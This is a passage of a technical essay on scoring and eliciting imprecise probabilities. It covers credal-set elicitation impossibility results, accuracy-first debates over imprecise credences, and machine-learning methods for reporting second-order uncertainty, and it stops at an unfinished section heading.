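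For several events, Schervish and colleagues add up the scores for a long list of events, with weights that shrink fast enough to keep the total finite. Gaps in the set then matter. Suppose two experts agree that events A and B are independent. The first gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.2, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.8. An even mixture of their opinions gives each event a probability of 0.5 but gives 0.28 to both happening together, where independence would require 0.25. Under the mixture, learning that B happened raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.56, although both experts believe it should leave the probability of A unchanged. E-admissibility returns only the two experts' opinions, whereas maximality also returns the mixtures and so loses the experts' agreement about independence.

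Γ-maximin does worse here because the answer also depends on how the question is asked. Suppose a quantity can be 1, 2 or 3 and the forecaster knows nothing else about it. If the elicitor asks for the probability that it is at most 1 and the probability that it is at most 2, and adds up the Brier scores, the forecaster reports one half for both, which implies that the value 2 has probability zero. If the elicitor asks about each value separately, she reports one third for each. If she then learns that the value isn't 1, her first set of answers implies that it must be 3, but if asked again she would give 2 and 3 a probability of one half each.

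That leaves E-admissibility as the rule under which this method recovers what the forecaster thinks. But one report reveals only one member of the set. The forecaster with the coin may report 0.25, and so may a forecaster who is sure that the chance is 0.25. Asking again won't necessarily tell them apart, because the first forecaster can give the same acceptable answer every time.

To recover the set, the elicitor needs the full list of acceptable reports, but the score provides no incentive to complete it. If the elicitor scores only one number, omitting the others doesn't change the penalty. If the elicitor scores the list as a unit, they are using a scoring rule for sets, and the impossibility theorems apply again. Scoring one entry drawn at random doesn't help either. For the list of 0.25 and 0.75, the average penalty would be 0.3125 whether the coin lands heads or tails, while the single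 number 0.5 has a penalty of 0.25. More generally, under a strictly proper rule, some other forecast always dominates a randomized one, a fact that Schervish and colleagues use in their proof.

The elicitor also has to know the forecaster's decision rule. A list of every number from 0.25 to 0.75 could come from someone who has that whole interval as their set of probabilities and uses E-admissibility, or from someone whose set contains only 0.25 and 0.75 and who uses maximality. The results establish which forecasts a cooperative agent would list, but they don't provide an incentive to cooperate.

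### Letting a lottery choose how to combine the probabilities

Singh and colleagues observe that people usually want forecasts in order to make decisions. A decision-maker who receives a set of probabilities needs a rule for aggregating them, such as averaging the expected results or considering only the worst one. In their scheme, the decision-maker announces the rule in advance, uses it to choose an action based on the reported set, and pays the forecaster a fixed fee plus a share of the resulting benefit. They call this a tailored score.

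If the forecaster applies the announced rule to her own credal set, she can't do better than to report honestly, because an honest report leads the decision-maker to take the action she herself would have chosen by that rule. Tailored scores are therefore proper for every aggregation rule.

These scoring rules are not strictly proper, because the decision-maker takes just one action and many different sets lead to it. Suppose the action is to pick a number and the loss is the Brier score of that number. If the decision-maker averages the two ends of the reported interval, the reports [0.4, 0.6] and [0.3, 0.7] both lead to 0.5, and so does a precise report of 0.5. All three also lead to 0.5 if the decision-maker minimizes the worst-case expected loss. Singh and colleagues prove that the problem affects every Pareto-efficient aggregation rule, meaning every rule that prefers one action to another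 whenever it has lower expected loss under all the probabilities in the set.

Their remedy is for the decision-maker to announce only a lottery over aggregation rules and draw the rule after the forecaster reports. For a single event, a fair coin toss between two rules is enough. On heads the decision-maker acts on the lower end of the reported set, and on tails on the upper end. Their general construction draws from all the weighted averages of the set's extreme points. The forecaster is to calculate her expected penalty for each possible draw, using the probability the drawn rule gives when applied to her own set, and then average these penalties over the lottery.

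Suppose a forecaster's credal set runs from 0.4 to 0.6, and a coin toss determines which end is used. On heads, she is to evaluate the result with her lower probability, 0.4. If she reported honestly, the decision-maker also acts on 0.4, and she expects a penalty of 0.24. On tails, both use 0.6, and she again expects 0.24. If she had instead reported a precise credence of 0.5, she would expect a penalty of 0.25 either way. Averaged over the toss, an error in either endpoint raises her expected penalty by half the square of that error, so only an honest report minimizes it.

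Singh and colleagues simulate the same credal set with a lottery that draws the weight on the lower end uniformly from 0 to 1. The honest interval then has a better expected score than any other report. Its expected penalty is about 0.247, compared with 0.25 for a precise report of 0.5. With a fixed weight of one half or the worst-case rule, other reports tie with the honest one.

The method requires a decision in which each probability has its own best action. Choosing whether to take an umbrella doesn't work, because taking it is best at every probability of rain above some threshold.

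It also requires something odd of the forecaster, who must accept a higher average penalty for her honest report than a precise report would get, whether or not the event happens. Suppose she honestly reports [0.4, 0.6] and the event happens. On heads the decision-maker acts on 0.4 and the penalty is 0.36, and on tails it is 0.16, for an average of 0.26. If the event does not happen, the two penalties swap and the average is still 0.26. A precise report of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25 in both cases. With the uniform lottery the gap is smaller, about 0.253 against 0.25, but the honest report still does worse.

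The discrepancy is stark for the vacuous interval, [0, 1]. Under the prescribed calculation, a forecaster with vacuous beliefs should expect zero penalty for reporting it, because she treats the event as impossible when calculating for heads and as certain when calculating for tails. But her penalty averaged over the coin toss is 0.5 whether or not the event occurs, twice the penalty for reporting a precise 0.5.

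The calculation is wrong because it uses a different probability of the event for each side of the toss, even though the toss has no effect on the event. The honest report [0.4, 0.6] has an expected penalty of 0.26 under any fixed probability, so no probability in her credal set gives 0.24. If the forecaster averages her penalty over the toss for each outcome of the event, she faces an ordinary continuous, real-valued score, and the theorem of Seidenfeld and colleagues applies to it.

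The lottery would still fail if it used the lower and upper scores, even though each works by itself on a Γ-maximin forecaster. Suppose such a forecaster has vacuous beliefs and a fair coin toss decides which score determines her penalty. If she applies Γ-maximin to each side of the toss separately, she expects a penalty of 1 for the honest report [0, 1] and 1.25 for [0.5, 0.5], so she reports honestly. If she applies it to the lottery as a whole, her expected penalty is 1 for the honest report and 0.75 for [0.5, 0.5], whether or not the event occurs, so she reports a precise credence of one half.

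Whether the forecaster reports honestly depends on whether she evaluates her report before the toss or as though it had already taken place. The elicitor could make the toss first, then ask for only one end of the interval and score it with that end's own rule. A Γ-maximin forecaster would answer honestly, but the elicitor would learn only that end. Asking a second Γ-maximin forecaster with the same interval for the other end would recover both, if such a forecaster exists.

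Singh and colleagues would reply that the forecaster has no rule of her own, so she takes one from the decision-maker. That explains how she resolves her indecision, but not why she should adopt a low probability on heads and a high one on tails when she could see that a different report has a lower average penalty in every outcome. The scheme is more convincing under another reading they offer, in which the credal set is the joint report of several forecasters with precise but conflicting opinions. If the toss picks one of two experts and that expert receives the Brier penalty for her own number, she has the usual reason to be honest.

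### Grading a set of probabilities without eliciting it

One can also ask for an interval directly. *Verbalizing LLM's Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities* (Yang, Muandet and colleagues, 2026) does this with language models, using prompts based on the theory of imprecise probabilities. Without a penalty there is no incentive to answer honestly, but one may still be able to judge afterwards how good the interval was.

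Fröhlich and Williamson (2024), in *Scoring Rules and Calibration for Imprecise Probabilities*, judge a forecast by the decisions it leads to and by the data. They assume that the data come from a set of probabilities, as when coins with different biases are tossed in a series, or when a population contains groups with different rates of a disease. The user of the forecast acts by Γ-maximin. The forecast's score is the user's loss, and its overall performance is the worst expected loss over the probabilities that generate the data.

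Suppose that the chance of rain varies from day to day between 0.2 and 0.3. A walker loses 1 by carrying an umbrella and 3.6 by getting wet without one. A gardener loses 1 by watering the plants and 1.35 if she doesn't water them and the day stays dry. Given the forecast [0.2, 0.3], the walker considers a chance of rain of 0.3. Leaving the umbrella behind then has an expected loss of 1.08, so he takes it. The gardener considers a chance of 0.2, at which not watering also has an expected loss of 1.08, so she waters. No single-number forecast would lead both of them to these decisions, because the walker would take the umbrella only if the forecast were at least 0.278, and the gardener would water only if it were at most 0.259.

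Fröhlich and Williamson prove that a forecast equal to the set behind the data never does worse than any other constant forecast, whatever the user's losses are. Their score is therefore proper, but it is not strictly proper for any given loss function. For the walker alone, a precise forecast of 0.3 is as good as the interval, and they show that every loss function allows such ties for at least some sets. If the losses are known and only one action is optimal under the hardest probability in the set, a precise forecast is always good enough. They also prove a guarantee weaker than strict propriety. If a constant forecast differs from the true set by more than leaving out mixtures of its members, some possible user would do strictly worse with that forecast than with the true set. An interval is therefore useful when the forecaster doesn't know who will use the forecast.

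This doesn't get around the impossibility theorems, and Fröhlich and Williamson don't claim that it does. The set their score favors is a property of the weather, regardless of what anyone believes. The score favors a forecaster's private credal set only if it happens to match that set.

The other common test of a forecast is calibration. A forecaster is calibrated if the claims they give probability p come true in a share p of cases. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, uses a more general version, in which the predictions for a set of events must add up to the number of those events that happen. If the forecast probability of rain is 0.6 on each of a hundred days, it should rain on sixty of them. An obvious extension to intervals would require the number of rainy days to lie between the sum of the lower probabilities and the sum of the upper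 ones. The vacuous forecast can't fail this test, because it only requires the number of rainy days to be between zero and a hundred.

Fröhlich and Williamson define imprecise calibration in terms of a hypothetical insurance sale. The forecaster insures the user against losses from following the forecast, at a premium equal to the worst expected loss according to the forecast. The forecast is calibrated if, in the worst case over the probabilities behind the data, the premium exactly covers the expected loss, and sub-calibrated if the premium covers at least that much.

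With a flimsier umbrella, the walker loses 1 on a dry day and 1.5 on a wet one. Without it, she loses 5 if it rains. Given the forecast [0.2, 0.3], she takes the umbrella, and the premium and the worst expected loss are both 1.15, so the forecast is calibrated. With [0.2, 0.25], the premium is only 1.125, which is less than the worst expected loss, so the forecast is neither calibrated nor sub-calibrated. With the vacuous forecast, the premium is 1.5, which exceeds the worst expected loss by 0.35, so the forecast is sub-calibrated but not calibrated.

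The vacuous forecast is always sub-calibrated, because its premium is the largest loss the chosen action could bring. Fröhlich and Williamson defend the lenient version of the test because underestimating a loss is usually more dangerous than overestimating it. They also strengthen the test by applying it separately within groups of cases, such as the days on which the forecast led to the same action. The vacuous forecast still passes the lenient version in every group.

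Precise forecasters can also pass a calibration test without much skill, by giving the long-run frequency of rain every day, but they must at least know that frequency. The vacuous forecast fails the stricter version of the imprecise test only when the loss from the recommended action varies with the outcome. Under the Brier score, the recommended action for the vacuous forecast is 0.5, the premium is 0.25, and the loss is 0.25 whether or not it rains, so a forecaster who knows nothing is perfectly calibrated. Fröhlich and Williamson also prove that the forecast with the best score can fail the calibration test.

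## Does the impossibility show that imprecise credences are irrational?

Accuracy-first epistemology is the view that credences are rational or irrational because of how close they are to the truth. Joyce, who has done much to develop this view, wanted a defense of the probability axioms that was about truth rather than money. A Dutch book shows that incoherent credences can be expensive, which is a practical objection to them.

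Joyce also thinks that evidence like the urn's calls for an imprecise credence. This is hard to reconcile with his view, quoted in Schoenfield's *The Accuracy and Rationality of Imprecise Credences* (2017), that rules of evidence have "no independent normative status" and exist only to serve accuracy. If that view is right, the forecaster who holds [0.3, 1] needs a reason based on accuracy to hold that interval instead of a number inside it. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler's inconsistency theorem showed that, given their other assumptions, she can't regard her interval as the only rational state. Two further results suggest that accuracy gives her no reason to hold it.

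### Every interval scores like some number

For the first result, Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler weaken one assumption. A rational believer must still find her own belief state rational, but she may now find others rational too. They also assume that a state is irrational if another is more accurate whatever the truth. Together, these assumptions imply that no belief state can be less accurate than another in both outcomes.

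They then add three conditions on how sets of credences compare. If every member of one set is closer to the truth than every member of another, the first set is more accurate. Adding members that are all further from the truth can't make a set more accurate. They call this Savage's Omelet Law, since bad eggs don't improve an omelet. Adding members that are no further from the truth can't make a set less accurate.

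Their Theorem 4.1 is that, on any numerical, continuous measure of inaccuracy that meets these conditions, for each imprecise credence in a proposition there is a precise credence within its range that is just as inaccurate whether the proposition is true or false.

If the proposition is true, the interval's inaccuracy lies between those of its two ends, so by continuity some number t in the interval has the same inaccuracy as the interval itself. Likewise, some number f in the interval has the same inaccuracy as the interval if the proposition is false. If t is lower than f, any number r between them is more accurate than the interval in both cases, because r is closer to the truth than t if the proposition is true and closer than f if it is false. If t is higher than f, any r between them is less accurate than the interval in both cases. Since no state may be less accurate than another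 in both cases, t and f must be the same number.

The rules that penalize width fail in both ways. For the interval [0.25, 0.75], t is lower than f under the full penalty, and every precise credence between t and f scores better than the interval. Under a quarter of the penalty, t is higher than f, and the interval scores better than a precise credence of 0.5.

Scoring each interval by its midpoint satisfies all the conditions. The urn's [0.3, 1] then gets the same Brier score as a precise credence of 0.65, which is 0.1225 if the ball is red and 0.4225 if it isn't. The vacuous interval, as before, gets the same score as a precise 0.5. Using the lower end or a weighted average of the two ends instead would only change which number represents the interval.

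### The mystery coin

Schoenfield reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Suppose your only evidence about a coin is that its chance of landing heads is between 0.05 and 0.95. On what Schoenfield calls the standard imprecise view, you must then have the imprecise credence [0.05, 0.95], and a credence of 0.5 would be irrational.

The argument rests on a principle called Permission, which says that if, on every acceptable measure, some other state is at least as accurate as yours whatever the truth, then rationality can't require yours. By the same appeal to continuity as before, under any numerical measure some precise credence is exactly as inaccurate as the interval if the coin lands heads. If the two differed in accuracy when the coin lands tails, one would weakly dominate the other. Schoenfield rules this out because defenders of the standard view think that each of these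 states is required by some evidence, and evidence could hardly require a state that another one dominates. So the two are equally accurate if the coin lands tails as well, and by Permission rationality can't require the interval.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler say that their theorem draws on this result, but the assumptions differ. Schoenfield assumes a stronger requirement of rationality, which excludes even weakly dominated states, but assumes little about the measure. Theorem 4.1 excludes only states that do worse in both outcomes, so it needs the extra conditions on how sets compare. With those conditions, it also shows that the matching number lies inside the interval.

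Schoenfield has a second argument that doesn't need numerical scores. She assumes that accuracy depends only on which propositions are true and how confident you are in each. With the mystery coin, you have the interval [0.05, 0.95] for heads and the same interval for tails. However the coin lands, you have that interval for one truth and one falsehood, so your state is equally accurate either way. The same is true if you have a credence of 0.5 in each. If the interval were more accurate than 0.5 when the coin lands heads, it would also be more accurate when the coin lands tails, and so would dominate a credence that is sometimes required. The interval is therefore never more accurate than 0.5, whatever kind of object we use for the score.

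By the same reasoning, 0.5 is never more accurate than the interval. So if imprecise credences are permitted, nothing can require a credence of 0.5, even in a coin you know to be fair. That contradicts the Principal Principle, the widely held rule that your credence should match the chance when you know it. Schoenfield concludes that accuracy-first philosophers who want to keep this rule should deny that imprecise credences are permitted with evidence of this kind. If they deny this, they lose their reason for insisting that nothing dominates an imprecise state.

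### If inaccuracy is not a single number

Joyce himself replied, in a conversation that Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler report, that only a precise credence has an inaccuracy that is a single number. A natural way to develop this is to give an imprecise credence the set of all its members' scores. Under the Brier score, the inaccuracy of [1/3, 2/3] is then the whole range from 1/9 to 4/9, whichever way the coin lands. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 1/4, which lies within that range, so neither score is clearly better.

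This blocks the proofs that rely on numbers, but not Schoenfield's second argument. Berger and Das point out in *Accuracy and Credal Imprecision* that if the two states are incomparable in every outcome, accuracy at most permits you to hold the interval and gives you no reason to prefer it. Joyce wants more than permission, since he thinks a precise 0.5 would be irresponsible.

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler also object that Joyce's reply would count against combining the accuracy of different beliefs into one score. Someone may firmly believe that it often rains in Seattle and that Munich is in northern Germany. The first belief is accurate and the second is inaccurate, so her overall score depends on how much weight each gets. If Joyce won't reduce an interval's scores to one number, it is unclear why he may reduce hers. But he can't easily give up combined scores, because the accuracy argument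 for the probability axioms compares them.

### If evidence settles what accuracy leaves open

Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler accept the tie. They argue that the demand to find only one's own state rational came from experimenters, who need it to get honest reports, and that nobody has shown that rationality requires it. Joyce defends the demand by arguing that a believer undermines herself if she thinks some other state is more accurate than her own. That is a good reason not to rank one's own state below another, but it doesn't rule out ranking the two equally.

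On their account, whether an imprecise credence is rational depends on the quality of the evidence. They compare a historian who knows that President Chester Arthur wore mutton chops with a man who believes it because he thinks every nineteenth-century president wore them. The two beliefs are equally accurate, but the historian has better evidence. In the same way, a credence of 0.5 may suit someone who has tossed a coin many times, while the vacuous interval may suit someone who has never seen the coin, even if the two states are equally accurate.

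This seems to me the most natural thing to say about the urn, but as Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler acknowledge, it gives up the claim that accuracy alone determines what is rational.

It also needs the evidence to constrain which credence to hold, because when two credences tie in accuracy, accuracy alone doesn't rule out switching between them. Builes, Horowitz and Schoenfield, in *Dilating and Contracting Arbitrarily*, object that standard accuracy-based approaches make it rational to switch back and forth between a precise and an imprecise credence without learning anything. They develop an alternative on which an arbitrary move from imprecise to precise can be rational, but never the reverse.

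Berger and Das raise a harder problem. Some imprecise states are less accurate than a precise state whatever happens, rather than tied with it. Suppose you know nothing about the bias of a four-sided die, so your credence for each side is the interval from 0 to 1. Under the midpoint score, this is as accurate as a credence of 0.5 in each side, which has a total Brier penalty of 1 whichever side comes up. A credence of 0.25 in each side always has a lower penalty of 0.75.

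Replacing the midpoint with another number doesn't help. If the interval from 0 to 1 always gets the same score as a precise credence of x, the credences for a four-sided die add up to 1 only if x is 1/4, and those for a five-sided die only if x is 1/5. So for at least one of the dice, your state is as accurate as a set of incoherent credences, and some coherent set is more accurate however the die lands.

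The argument assumes that the accuracy of a whole state depends only on the accuracy of its parts. A defender of imprecision could reject this, since scoring each side separately ignores that the probabilities in each member of the credal set add up to 1. They could instead score the set as a whole by its average member, which gives each side of the four-sided die 0.25. This avoids the loss but restores the tie, so the choice would still have to rest on evidence.

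### Weighing two kinds of error

In *IP Scoring Rules*, Konek (2019) urged researchers to find an accuracy-based justification for imprecise probabilities. The measures in *Evaluating Imprecise Forecasts* (Konek 2023) start from the gambles a believer would accept. For a single event, we can think of these gambles as buying or selling, at various prices, a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. The forecaster with [0.3, 1] buys at prices up to 0.3, sells only at 1, and does neither at prices in between.

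If the ball isn't red, she loses money on every ticket she bought, and accepting a losing gamble is a type 1 error. She also missed the chance to sell tickets priced between 0.3 and 1, and failing to accept a winning gamble is a type 2 error. Someone with vacuous credences makes no type 1 errors but every possible type 2 error. Inaccuracy is the total of both kinds of error, with larger losses and larger missed gains counting for more.

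Suppose the tickets are spread evenly over the prices and the penalties are scaled so that precise credences have their usual Brier scores. If making a false judgment and missing a true one count equally as errors, [0.25, 0.75] has a penalty of 0.3125 in either outcome, compared with 0.25 for a precise 0.5. Every interval does worse than its own midpoint. But if false judgments count three times as much as missed true ones, the penalty for [0.25, 0.75] falls to 0.1875, while the penalty for 0.5 stays at 0.25. A believer who cares more about avoiding false judgments than about missing true ones therefore has an accuracy-based reason to be imprecise.

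The drawback of these weights is that for every precise credence strictly between 0 and 1, some interval scores better in both outcomes. This includes a credence of 0.5 that a coin known to be fair will land heads. Berger and Das raise this objection to an earlier rule of Konek's, which averages the scores of the most and least accurate members of the set and gives the same numbers here. Some intervals also score worse than others in both outcomes. The urn's [0.3, 1] has penalties of about 0.12 and 0.32, while [0.4, 0.85] has lower penalties of about 0.11 and 0.30.

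Konek doesn't expect one measure to suit every state. The goal is that each coherent state should have some reasonable measure on which nothing dominates it, and on which every incoherent state is dominated. The 2023 paper gets part of the way:

- It proves that if the charge for an error is proportional to the amount at stake, with the same proportion for both kinds, a precise believer expects her own state to be the most accurate, even compared with imprecise ones.
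- It gives a test for whether some small change would make a state more accurate in every outcome. In an example with three possible outcomes and a heavier charge for type 1 errors, only coherent states pass.
- Also for three outcomes, it gives a recipe that takes a credal set, under mild conditions, and builds a measure on which that set passes the test.

Konek calls the recipe "lamentably baroque". Whether incoherent states lose on the measures it produces depends on two conjectures that the paper doesn't prove. The extension to more than three outcomes depends on the same conjectures and hasn't been worked out. The test also covers only small changes, so a state could pass it even if a very different state does better in every outcome.

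Even if all this can be done, a believer would still need a reason to weigh her errors in the way that favors her credal set. She knows that at least three of the urn's ten balls are red, but she can't infer from that how much worse it is to accept a bad bet than to miss a good one.

### If there is no fact about which credence she has

Levinstein (2019), in *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences*, argues that the case against imprecision fails if we understand an imprecise credence as an indeterminate one. On this reading, it is unsettled which precise credence the forecaster has, so she doesn't have a special kind of belief that competes with precise credences for accuracy.

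Levinstein traces some of this indeterminacy to the agent's values. William James observed that seeking truth and avoiding error are different aims, and a rational person may not have settled how to balance them. If different balances favor different credences, her credence may be unsettled too. This explains how someone who cares only about accuracy could end up without a precise credence. It is less clear whether the same explanation applies to the urn, where the range from 0.3 to 1 comes from the number of balls she has seen.

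Schoenfield also mentions indeterminacy as an alternative to the standard view, so the two may be closer than they look. Both allow that people may lack precise credences, but Schoenfield denies that accuracy could require anyone to adopt a set of them.

Carr (2015), in *Chancy Accuracy and Imprecise Credence*, observes that only some combinations of accuracy measure and decision rule recommend imprecision. Carr proposes measuring how close a credence is to the event's chance instead of its truth value. That suits coins and urns, but it changes the original aim of accuracy-first philosophers.

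### Holding a belief and drawing it out

The impossibility results therefore count against the rationality of imprecise credences only if accuracy is the sole source of rational requirements. Anyone who thinks that evidence matters in its own right can accept every theorem and still hold the credence [0.3, 1]. Rejecting accuracy-first epistemology does not help with elicitation, which is a separate problem. If an interval and a number receive the same penalty in both outcomes, a forecaster may be rational to hold the interval, but the penalty gives her no reason to report it rather than the number.

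Successful elicitation also doesn't show that a state is accurate. Seidenfeld and colleagues apply two scores in strict order of priority, which lead a Γ-maximin forecaster to report their true interval for a single event. But Schoenfield notes that, as a measure of accuracy, the same method ranks a credence of 0.5 above the mystery coin's interval whether the coin lands heads or tails. The first-priority penalties for heads and tails add up to 1.905 for the interval [0.05, 0.95] and 1.5 for a credence of 0.5.

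A score can also be useful without eliciting anyone's credal set. Konek reports that during the COVID-19 pandemic, a forecasting hub funded by the US Centers for Disease Control graded intervals for quantities such as case numbers. The score penalized each interval for its width and added a further penalty if the true number fell outside it. This encouraged modelers to report the central range of their predictions, which a forecaster with one precise probability distribution can do. The range contains possible case numbers, not the possible probabilities that make up a credal set.

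Konek even doubts that we should always want honesty from an imprecise forecaster. A forecaster who fears error too much may hold intervals too wide to guide any decision, and a score that gives her an incentive to narrow them could elicit useful information. Public health officials might want to give forecasters who worry too little about false judgments an incentive to widen theirs. In either case, the officials would get a report that suits their purposes, but they couldn't read the forecaster's own credal set from it.

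## Can a learner be trained to report doubt about its own probabilities?

A program may give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads because it has data from enough tosses to establish that the coin is fair, or because it has no data about the coin. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example, in which a model uses an X-ray to predict a 50% chance that a patient will need a cast. The scan may be ambiguous, so that half of all patients with scans like it need a cast. Or the scan may be clear to an expert, but the model can't distinguish scans that show the need for a cast from those that don't. More training could help only in the second case.

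Machine-learning researchers distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, the doubt that would remain even if one knew the true probability, from epistemic uncertainty, which is doubt about the probability itself. To express both, many systems report a second-order distribution, a probability distribution over the possible values of a probability. Unlike a credal set, which only lists candidate probabilities, it assigns each one a weight.

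For coins, the usual choice is the Beta family. Suppose a learner starts by treating every chance of heads from 0 to 1 as equally likely. That belief is Beta(1,1). After 49 heads and 49 tails, it becomes Beta(50,50). Both distributions have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation falls from about 0.29 to about 0.05.

The Brier score separates the two kinds of doubt. A forecaster who knows the coin's chance of heads, θ, expects a penalty of θ(1 − θ), which averages 0.167 under Beta(1,1) and 0.2475 under Beta(50,50). A forecaster who doesn't know θ and reports 0.5 expects a penalty of 0.25 under both. Not knowing θ therefore adds 0.083 to the expected penalty under Beta(1,1) and 0.0025 under Beta(50,50), and each increase equals the variance of that second-order distribution. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as this increase in expected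 penalty for any strictly proper score.

### Two beliefs with the same mean

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, asked whether any loss (the machine learning term for a penalty) could give a learner a reason to report its second-order distribution honestly. They concluded that no loss seems to do this if it compares the report with a single outcome.

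Suppose the learner reports a distribution R and receives a penalty of L₁(R) if the coin lands heads and L₀(R) if it lands tails. If the chance of heads is θ, the expected penalty is θL₁(R) + (1 − θ)L₀(R). The learner doesn't know θ, so it averages this over its own belief. The expression is a straight line in θ, so averaging only replaces θ with its mean, m:

m·L₁(R) + (1 − m)·L₀(R).

Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have mean m = 0.5, so any given report has the same expected penalty whichever of the two beliefs a learner holds. No loss can therefore be strictly proper, because it would have to give Beta(1,1) a lower expected penalty than Beta(50,50) when the learner believes Beta(1,1), and a higher one when the learner believes Beta(50,50).

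Unlike the theorem about intervals, this argument needs no assumption about continuity. The learner, unlike a forecaster with an interval, has a single probability with which to calculate an expected penalty, but the calculation uses nothing else about its belief.

More tosses don't help either if the learner adds up a penalty for each one. The expected total over a thousand tosses is a thousand times the expression above, so it still depends only on the mean.

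A loss can still be weakly proper. If each report receives the Brier score of its mean, honesty is never worse than another report, although the learner can then report any spread without penalty. Bengs and colleagues state a theorem that no loss can be even weakly proper if it is almost continuous and always favors the report whose mean gave the actual outcome a higher probability. This theorem rules out too much, because the Brier score of the mean meets both conditions and is proper. Their conclusion about strictly proper losses still holds, since the equal-means argument is enough to prove it.

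One explanation for the failure is that the learner reports a distribution over probabilities, but the loss compares it with an outcome. To score this report as we score ordinary forecasts, we would need to observe a series of probabilities drawn from the distribution, but a coin has only one probability of landing heads.

### Losses that set the doubt themselves

*Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) had already examined the losses then in use. One popular method, evidential deep learning, trains a network to output a second-order distribution directly. The simplest loss for this purpose averages an ordinary score over the reported distribution.

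With the Brier score, this average equals the Brier score of the mean plus the variance of the report. Whichever way a coin lands, a report of Beta(1,1) gets a penalty of 0.333, Beta(50,50) gets 0.2525, and a report that the chance is exactly 0.5 gets 0.25. The learner therefore does best to claim certainty about the chance, whatever it believes. The 2022 paper proves this for every convex score, including the logarithmic one. If a learner has seen one toss and it landed heads, it minimizes its loss by reporting certainty that the coin always lands heads.

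The usual remedy is to add a regularization term that penalizes the learner for departing from the flat distribution. A parameter, λ, sets the size of the penalty. For the Brier score, the best report is a normal distribution centered on the observed share of heads and cut off at 0 and 1. Its variance before the cut-off is λ/2, so a λ of 0.02 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a λ of 0.0002 gives 0.01. Because the penalty applies again with every training example, the learner reports the same doubt after ten tosses as after ten million with the same share of heads.

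The paper also reports simulations in which doubt does shrink as tosses accumulate, as it would if the penalty were applied once to the whole sample. The simulations measure doubt by the report's entropy, which ranges from 0 for certainty to about 10 for a flat distribution. After 10,000 tosses with λ at 0.5, the average entropy was 4.37 for a fair coin and 4.36 for a biased coin with a 5% chance of heads. Bayesian updating from a flat prior would give about 4.37 for the fair coin but only 3.17 for the biased one. With λ at 0.1, the learner's doubt was about right for the biased coin, at 3.21, but too low for the fair coin, at 3.44. The right value of λ therefore depends on the coin's chance of heads, which the learner doesn't know.

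Bengs and colleagues prove that if λ is too small, the learner is certain from the start, and that if it is too large, some doubt remains no matter how much data arrives. A designer could lower λ as the data grow, but then that schedule determines how much doubt the learner reports.

### Tossing the same coin twice

The equal-means argument fails if the loss depends on two outcomes together. If a coin lands heads with probability θ on each toss, the chance that it lands heads twice is θ². The average of θ² over a second-order distribution is the square of the mean plus the variance. Beta(1,1) and Beta(50,50) both have mean 1/2, but this average is 1/3 for the first and about 0.2525 for the second.

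An elicitor can therefore ask for two ordinary probabilities, that the first toss lands heads and that both tosses do, and score each answer with the Brier score. A learner with the belief Beta(1,1) should answer 1/2 and 1/3. Answering 0.2525 to the second question would raise its expected penalty by about 0.0065. Subtracting the square of the first answer from the second gives 1/12, the variance of its belief.

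Two tosses reveal the mean and variance, but not the whole distribution. Someone who thinks the coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be 0.211 or 0.789 would also answer 1/2 and 1/3. Four tosses can distinguish this belief from Beta(1,1), since it gives four heads a probability of 0.194 rather than 0.2. Ahdritz and colleagues show that k outcomes are enough to recover the averages of θ, θ² and so on up to θᵏ. The expected value of any loss on k outcomes depends only on those averages, so no such loss can separate all beliefs. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k.

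### Training on pairs of answers

Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024), in *Experts Don't Cheat*, turned this idea into a training method. Each training input comes with two independent answers. The network predicts the first, then sees it and predicts the second, and training applies the logarithmic score to its prediction for the pair. If the network knows the true probabilities, seeing the first answer doesn't help it predict the second. A learner with the belief Beta(1,1) about a coin's chance of heads should raise its probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3 after seeing one head, while a learner with Beta(50,50) should raise it only to about 0.505. The original probability times the rise gives the variance of the learner's belief, which for Beta(1,1) is 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.

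If a network's predictions for pairs are calibrated, the variance it reports provably equals the actual variance of the true probabilities among the inputs it doesn't distinguish. For example, if half the coins in a set always land heads and half always land tails, but they all look alike to the network, a calibrated network should report a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4.

Bengs and colleagues objected that a second-order distribution has no ground truth. Training on pairs provides one by changing the target to the mix of true chances in a group of cases that the network treats alike. That mix is not quite the learner's own belief. A network that has seen only a few coins from the bag may also be unsure what the mix is, and a calibrated variance doesn't include that further doubt.

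The main experiment used CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs, each labeled by more than fifty people. The networks predicted what share of people would choose each label. Johnson and colleagues compared each method's reported variance with its actual squared error. In a harder version, they added extra labels and scrambled the middle of each picture.

| Method | Reported variance | Actual squared error | Reported variance, harder version | Actual squared error, harder version |
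|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, better network design | 0.054 | 0.052 | 0.153 | 0.150 |
| Pairs, standard network | 0.052 | 0.068 | 0.134 | 0.154 |
| Eight separate networks | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.014 | 0.148 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.053 | 0.430 | 0.031 | 0.418 |

The third method measures doubt by how much eight separately trained networks disagree. On the harder version, their error nearly tripled but their disagreement stayed the same. With the better design, the network trained on pairs reported about the right amount of doubt on both versions, and it was as accurate as the eight networks combined on the original one.

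In another experiment, a small language model learned to make true statements about the digits of π. Such a model may give a true sentence a low probability because many other sentences are also true. Johnson and colleagues therefore divide the probability of a sentence by its probability after the model has been shown the same sentence from an expert. If the model has learned the digit, the ratio should be 1. For a calibrated model, the share of false statements is at most 1 minus the average ratio, and this limit roughly held in the experiment. In rare cases, however, the ratio was around 10,000, although it can't exceed 1 for a calibrated model. The guarantee depends on how well the model is calibrated on pairs of whole sentences, and good calibration on these is hard to achieve.

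### Copied answers, sample sizes and single-outcome tests

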